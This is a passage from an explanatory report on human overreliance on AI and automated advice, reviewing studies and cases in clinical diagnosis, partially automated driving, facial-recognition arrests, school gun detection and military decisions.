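The physicians' choices made the errors harder to discover. In the second experiment, a typical participant treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. About five of the seven or so untreated patients also recovered, so the recovery rate was the same with and without the drug. But the participant had seen many treated patients recover and very few untreated cases, which could make the drug look effective. In a real hospital the comparison would be harder still, since outcomes arrive late and patients differ in many other ways.

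Following the labels at first was reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and had not been told whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification under such uncertainty may be sensible, but they argue that the recoveries should still have changed the final ratings. It may not have mattered much that the labels supposedly came from an AI. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable did not follow its labels more closely. In 2025, the same researchers had found the same pattern among internet users, who saw wrong labels that were not attributed to an AI.

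### How far doctors move towards the advice

Advice can also influence doctors who don't adopt it outright. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the estimates of a working AI system. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images.

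The researchers were looking for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been given. They modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × AI's estimate.

The weight w ranges from 0, where the expert ignores the AI, to 1, where she copies it. Experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and its weight grew under time pressure. Suppose an expert first estimates 20% and the AI says 40%. With w at 0.45, her final estimate is 29%. A common form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells to work reliably, so if the true figure is 20%, the AI has led her to accept a sample she would have correctly rejected. The laboratory may then miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment.

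Such reversals, in which an expert's answer moved from the right side of the 25% line to the wrong side after wrong advice, made up about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates. Time pressure did not make them more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled experts who had been right, because the total also includes estimates for which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. But experts who repeat an estimate after two weeks will sometimes change their minds without any advice, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often.

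Anchoring can help, because averaging two independent estimates usually gives a better one, and the experts' estimates did improve overall with the AI. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

Experience also offered some protection in an earlier study of mammograms, though much less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

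| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble a good reputation on a small scale, although the study did not test what would have happened without them. As in the Pakistani trial, correct advice probably helped the radiologists, so part of each gap comes from losing that help.

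Doctors handled bad advice much better in an experiment on sepsis treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions, but not in some kinds of complex cases, where it performed significantly worse. The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians, who chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance. Some physicians saw the treatment the AI recommended, others saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid.

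| What the AI showed | Best choices if physicians had always followed it | Best choices physicians actually made |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |
| Nothing | – | 47.1% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They may have done better than physicians with no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment close to it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. These adjusted plans were usually much better than plans that differed more from the recommendation. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder. One felt as though "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

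Physicians using the sepsis system still sometimes relied on it too much. They chose exactly what the AI recommended in 27% of cases, compared with 8% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor. But a slightly wrong dose can still help a doctor find the right one, whereas a wrong diagnosis may lead the doctor in the wrong direction entirely. The sepsis system also produced its own mistakes, while Qazi and colleagues deliberately wrote the wrong advice they tested. This may explain much of the difference between the two results.

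### Systems that are wrong about particular patients

An AI's errors are especially worrying when they repeatedly affect the same kind of patient. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would notice such errors. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause in each case.

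Each clinician first saw two vignettes without AI. Three of the next six came with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One version of the biased model gave high pneumonia scores to patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

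| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, which could easily be due to chance. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the patient's condition, and that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Such harm can also fall more heavily on some patients than an average shows, as in the earlier calculation with two groups.

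The same team then tried hiding the bad predictions. In Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 259 clinicians chose treatments for similar patients. For conditions where the AI was likely to mislead them, they chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Other clinicians saw a message in place of those predictions, saying that the decision was left to them. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but they missed needed treatments more often than clinicians did without AI.

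They may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. This complicates policies that let an AI handle the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to people. Simulations of such policies usually assume that a doctor who gets a case back will treat it as if the AI did not exist. The experiment also gave the policy an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction.

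*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, describes a bias that nobody at the bedside could have spotted, whereas a clinician looking at an X-ray has at least some chance of spotting a biased prediction. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. It ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care.

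If two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 in the coming year and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, will cost $7,000, an algorithm that ranks need by predicted cost will rank the second patient as less in need, even if its predictions are perfect. In a real algorithm that used predicted cost this way, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

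The algorithm predicted costs, as its developers had asked, so a test of those predictions would have made it look sound. Researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model by testing it on another hospital's patients, but a similar test would have missed this bias if it had also used cost as the measure. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with signs of actual illness. It would be unfair to accuse individual doctors of overreliance here, since no reasonable check of one patient's score would have revealed the problem. The health systems could have checked, because they had records of both cost and illness.

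### Patients who consult chatbots

Patients usually have less medical knowledge than doctors to check an answer against. In a 2025 experiment by Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 300 people without medical training read answers to health questions. Doctors wrote some of the answers and a language model generated the rest. Physicians sorted the AI answers into more accurate and less accurate ones. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the more accurate AI answers highest, and the less accurate ones about as highly as the doctors' answers.

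DHInsights reports that the researchers warned of participants' strong tendency to seek unnecessary care or unsafe treatment because of wrong answers. Participants were saying what they would do about a question on a screen, and some would presumably have asked a pharmacist or a relative first. The result also does not show a special faith in AI, because participants could not tell who wrote the answers and seem to have trusted the ones that read well.

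Medical training helps people resist AI diagnoses that are wrong but well explained. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, ranging from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. Wrong diagnoses misled participants with clinical training much less than those without it, but still misled some of them. When patients arrive at a clinic convinced by such a diagnosis, the doctor also has to talk them out of it.

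Chatbots can also fail patients in ways other than overtrust. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford reported a trial in 2026 in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever sources they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right kind of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the comparison group on either measure.

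Some users left out important symptoms. Others received a correct suggestion during the conversation but did not include it in their answer, which is underreliance. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the trial shows why a chatbot's score on medical questions is a poor guide to how well patients will do with it. The models themselves chose the right kind of care only 56.3% of the time, so a patient who always followed their advice would often have sought the wrong kind of care.

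### Trials in which AI improved care

The best evidence that AI can help comes from breast cancer screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software rated each examination to decide whether one or two radiologists would read it, and helped them find suspicious areas. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

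Detecting more cancers does not necessarily mean missing fewer, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
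|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to count screening with AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. The trial is therefore good evidence that screening with AI did not miss many more cancers, but not that it missed fewer.

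These rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, while there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. If all the extra cancers found with AI would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have dropped by about 80, not 11. Chance may explain part of this gap, but the rest would mean that many of the extra cancers would have appeared later or never. Finding a dangerous tumour years early can save a woman's life, but treating one that would never have troubled her only harms her. Longer follow-up would show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

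The radiologists in this trial may sometimes have looked less carefully at examinations that the AI had rated as low-risk, but if so, the harm did not cancel the benefits. A radiologist who follows a good system too readily can still do better than one who works without it. This is compatible with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues, because they made the AI wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

Trials of language models have produced less consistent benefits. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors vignettes to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with only conventional resources, so the doctors who had access to it evidently missed much of what it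 could offer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and work suggesting that doctors benefit more if they have training in AI or if the system is part of a collaborative workflow.

The format of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a radiology experiment in which a model's standard answer raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Physicians with advice from the model still did better overall than those without it, and the paper reports that the format had a large effect. In the sepsis experiment, a single recommendation led to better decisions than a list of options to avoid, although both came from the same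 underlying system. A hospital cannot assume that the benefit in one trial will carry over to a product that presents similar advice differently.

### Loss of skill

An AI system that improves care could still make doctors worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after.

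Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). This drop of six patients in every 100 is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts may become less focused and less motivated when they work without them. This resembles the earlier finding that people with an automated aid wait for its alerts instead of scanning for themselves.

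But the study was observational, and other things changed along with the AI. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed, although the researchers adjusted for some of their characteristics. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months before. Since such tools have generally raised detection rates in randomised trials, the lower rate suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find or that the busier schedule reduced detection with or without AI.

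Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. A change in attention seems more likely, and it might disappear quickly if the doctors stopped using AI. Trainees could face a more lasting problem, because someone who trains with the prompts always on may never learn the skill. The doctors in this study were experienced, so it doesn't show whether that happens. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for a year and others without it, and then compare how well both groups did unaided.

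### From vignettes to hospital wards

Most of the evidence on wrong advice comes from vignettes because researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients. But a vignette leaves out much of what might help a doctor catch an error. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see whether a treatment works. She also knows that a mistake could kill someone. But she may be looking after a dozen patients and have no reason to suspect that anyone has tampered with the AI. Overreliance in practice could therefore be lower or higher than in the experiments.

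Researchers also choose how often the AI in a vignette is wrong, and this largely determines whether it seems to help or harm on average. In the 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If a share q of a hospital's cases resembled the biased ones and the rest resembled the standard ones, the average change would be

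2.9 × (1 − q) − 11.3 × q.

This is zero when q is about 20%. If q is lower, the hospital's average accuracy would improve, although the patients in the biased cases would still be worse off. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, which is a good way to detect overreliance but is little help in estimating the net effect of a system that is wrong one time in 50.

A few trials have looked for overreliance in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a chatbot that helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. A computer did hardly better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The notes also showed no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors had not simply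 adopted the chatbot's content.

It is good evidence against wholesale copying. But if the chatbot was usually right, doctors who followed it would have written much the same notes as doctors who reached the same conclusions themselves. A comparison of averages could also easily miss a few cases in which doctors followed a serious mistake. To find those cases, someone would have to establish independently what was wrong with each patient, as the Swedish researchers did by following women for two years after screening. Hospitals rarely do this for the AI systems they use every day.

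## Overreliance in driving, policing and military decisions

Investigators have studied drivers' overreliance on automated systems using records from modern cars, which often show whether the driver braked or steered before a crash. A crash is also harder to overlook than a doctor's decision to follow a wrong prediction, which a hospital may never discover. A driver may have only seconds to correct an error, and a crash may kill someone outside the car who never chose to rely on the system.

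### Supervising a car that rarely fails

With partial automation, a car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla has sold such a system as Autopilot, and Ford sells one as BlueCruise. As in the flight experiments, drivers' attention drifts when the system rarely fails, and they have a phone or a screen to turn to. They must also notice when the car fails to react. At 70 miles an hour, a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake for a stopped lorry gets about 31 metres closer to it every second.

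After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Tesla's Autopilot for the first time and did not identify a pattern of defects. A later investigation, described in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), reached a different conclusion. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In most of the others, the car left the road after losing grip or after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

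NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds. A car at 70 miles an hour travels more than 150 metres in that time, which is normally enough distance to stop on a dry road. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

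These figures are good evidence that the drivers were not paying attention, but people driving without automation also crash while looking at their phones. The figures also don't show how often Autopilot crashes compared with human drivers. Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

The case against Autopilot's design rests on other findings, including that drivers crashed even though they had satisfied its attention checks. Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, then switched its own steering off, which may have discouraged them from taking part in the driving. Rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed steering. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December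 2023 to improve the warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

Drivers also rely too much on other companies' systems. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 miles an hour, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and three people died. Each time, the car ahead had just swerved around the stationary car, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, attributes both crashes partly to overreliance. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone and was speeding through roadworks, so it is harder to tell how much overreliance contributed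 to her crash.

BlueCruise monitored where drivers were looking, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer. It also could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

### Is the name to blame?

NHTSA objected that the word "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, whereas most rivals use words such as "assist". In a 2019 survey of about 2,000 drivers by Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called Autopilot. The figure was 33% or lower for each of four systems with other names. The survey did not mention the carmakers, but many people presumably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's, so the answers may reflect the company's reputation as well as the name.

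A driver who thinks hands-free driving is safe may still watch the road, and the Ford crashes show that drivers can stop watching even when the system has no name like Autopilot. To isolate the name's effect, researchers would have to give drivers the same car with the system under different names and record where they looked. The crash investigations could not separate the name Autopilot from Tesla's publicity, steering and attention checks. The experiment on AI feedback for job interviews had a similar problem, because it presented the developer's name along with other impressive details.

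Courts have had to consider the name "Autopilot." In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. McGee later testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake. His testimony is unusually direct evidence of overtrust, although he had reason to shift some of the blame to the technology.

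The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that Tesla's choice of the name Autopilot showed it was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, alone and said carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", Carscoops reports. The company also pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the damages against the company were $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million as punishment.

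The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber supports Tesla and argues that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry.

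Another case concerned a driver who died when his Tesla hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023. A judge found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. Tesla settled in September 2026, before a jury could hear the case, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Even if a name is misleading, it may not have misled the driver in a particular crash. Tesla makes a similar point in a dispute with buyers over its self-driving claims, arguing that nothing proves all of them saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

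Not every crash linked to Autopilot involves overreliance. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that after a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system.

Some automation clearly prevents crashes. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as the same models without them. Emergency braking acts only when the driver has failed to, so it gives drivers less reason to look away than partial automation, which takes over the routine driving. The institute has found no convincing evidence that partial automation similarly reduces crashes. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting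 drivers turn emergency braking off while using BlueCruise, although it thought the Fords' braking probably could not handle stationary cars at night and at highway speed.

### From a facial recognition match to an arrest

A police officer who uses facial recognition usually has far more time to decide than a driver does. The search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. Software converts the face into numbers, compares them with those for the photographs in a database, and lists the most similar faces with a score for each. An examiner or detective then picks a candidate to investigate. The list can contain convincing lookalikes even if the culprit is not in the database.

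A similarity score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the person is guilty. Suppose a database contains ten million people, and one innocent person in a million would score 93% or more against a given picture. About ten innocent people would reach that score. If the culprit is in the database and also reaches it, each person with such a score has about a one in 11 chance of being the culprit, before considering any other evidence. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains more lookalikes.

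The detective therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the candidate's face, such as phone records, fingerprints or proof of where the candidate was, before applying for an arrest warrant. Showing the candidate's photograph to a witness is a poor substitute. The software selected the candidate for looking like the culprit, so an honest witness may pick the same face for the same reason.

In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after someone picked his photograph from a lineup. That person had not seen the theft and had only watched the security video from which police had taken the image for their facial recognition search. The search match and the lineup identification were not independent evidence against Williams, because both came from the same video.

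The case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, involved more warning signs. Police in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that a facial recognition search had given Dillon a score of 93%. When an investigator phoned him in December 2023, Dillon said he had never been to the town. Officers arrested him eight months later, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

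Dillon sued in June 2026. According to the ACLU of Florida, the civil liberties group representing him, the police left three important facts out of their warrant application: the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant involved, Dillon lived five hours away, and a search of licence plate cameras had found no trace of his car nearby. The camera search alone would not clear him, since he could have travelled another way, but a judge who knew all three facts would have had good reason to ask for more evidence. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

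Randal Reid spent nearly a week in jail in Georgia over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The detective's warrant application attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention the facial recognition match, so the judge could not ask how reliable it was. The sheriff's office later paid $200,000 to settle his lawsuit, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

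The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States due to police reliance on facial recognition. The true number is probably higher, because people who accept a plea deal or never learn about the search are not counted. Nobody knows how many searches lead to an arrest, so the count cannot give an error rate. The harm may also differ by race. By September 2023, at least five Black people had sued over such arrests (Fortune, 2023). Federal tests in 2019 found that many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces far more often than white ones, though the gap was small for some of the most accurate algorithms.

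These cases do not prove that officers trust software more than other leads, since a detective convinced by an anonymous tip might also ignore an alibi. But a caller has some reason to suspect the person they name, while a face search can pick out a stranger in another state whose only connection to the crime is a resemblance.

### A snack bag in Baltimore County

In the Baltimore County case, human reviewers caught the AI's mistake, but armed police still came. One evening in October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The school district used software from the company Omnilert to search images from 7,000 cameras for guns. The Baltimore Banner reports that the software's alerts went to principals and safety assistants at the school, and to security staff in the district's central office.

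Particle.news' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos* gives a timeline from district records. The software flagged a possible gun at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff cancelled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17, the principal reported it. Police arrived at about 7:23, pointed guns at Allen, and handcuffed and searched him. They found only the crisp packet. According to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*, the principal had not known her colleagues had cancelled the alert.

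The reviewers overruled the alert within two minutes, as a human check should. But the alert still reached someone who could act on it, and nobody told her of their decision for 11 minutes. The police said they had responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer who hears only that cannot tell that the report came from software that staff had already overruled.

The district and Omnilert both said the technology worked as intended. That is reasonable if the system is meant to send doubtful images to people, because one that never raised a false alarm would probably miss more guns. With 7,000 cameras, though, even one false alarm per camera every ten years would produce nearly two a day. Staff who dismiss alerts too readily could miss a real gun, and so could staff who rely on the software to find one. In January 2025, Omnilert's system did not detect the gun a student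 used in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school. The Nashville district attributed this to the placement of the cameras.

### Military decisions

Militaries have made fatal errors both by following automated systems and by rejecting them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

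Horowitz and Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects such decisions in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

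The researchers combined people's AI knowledge, experience and familiarity into one score. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while more knowledge helps them recognize its limits. But they did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so other differences between the groups may explain the pattern. Very few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Some of the advice was also right, so changing an answer was not always overreliance.

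Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested, which would be consistent with calibrated trust if the description was accurate. Their training may have helped, but they were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill.

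The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that rejecting good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the person. But 702 people had five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, which makes about 1,560 rounds in total, and the paper counts 1,592. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the person and the AI already agreed. If so, many of the supposed rejections were people keeping a correct answer.

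Better evidence of distrust comes from serving personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause much harm to bystanders. By contrast, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* found in two simulations that random advice from a robot reduced people's accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than one that someone was an enemy. People may become more cautious about a machine's advice when following it would mean killing someone, but experiments without real casualties can't establish how far this protects civilians in a war.

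An army can also rely too much on AI even if the officers who use it are unbiased. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers in Gaza spent only seconds reviewing targets from a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong, and attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If commanders set that level too low, an officer can follow the rules carefully and still approve too many wrong targets. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) argues that such systems matter partly because they increase the number of targets and the speed of attacks. If the number of attacks increases tenfold and the share of wrong targets stays the same, the number of mistakes also increases tenfold.

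People also respond to the kind of mistake a system makes. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to monitor simulated drones with an imperfect collision warning system. Some versions tended to miss dangers and others tended to give false alarms. The researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable, and both reduced trust by a similar amount. But participants acted on warnings more often when the system was prone to misses, and were more willing to do nothing when a system prone to false alarms gave no warning.

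It makes sense to act on a warning from a system that seldom gives false alarms, and to rely more on a system's silence than on its warnings if it warns about almost everything. A single trust score would not have distinguished trust in warnings from trust in silence. An army that wants soldiers to respond to every warning therefore has to limit false alarms, even if the soldiers say they trust the system.

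The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, and has saved pilots who lost consciousness. Test pilots' trust in it depended partly on whether it avoided needless interventions and flew escape manoeuvres much like their own.

### Following a faulty robot

An emergency may lead people to follow a machine they have just seen fail. In 2016, Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and colleagues at Georgia Tech had 26 volunteers follow a guide robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot performed badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot's directions towards an exit at the back of the building, although they could have left through the marked door they had entered through.

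The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that Robinette's team had expected some volunteers, but not all, to trust the robot. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure in the smoke, according to Complex Events' *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

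The volunteers may also have thought that a university would not put them in real danger, or that a robot that navigates badly might still have correct information about the exits. The study did not test whether they would have followed a person or a lit sign just as readily. In small follow-up tests, however, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

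### Time, feedback and who pays

| Decision | Time to check | Feedback after an error | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising a partly automated car | Seconds | Immediate after a crash, but a distracted driver may not notice a near miss | The driver, passengers and other road users |
| Arresting someone after a face match | Often days or months | Slow, and sometimes none | The person arrested |
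| Responding to a school gun alert | Minutes or less | Quick after a false alarm | The student police confront, or the victims if a gun is real |
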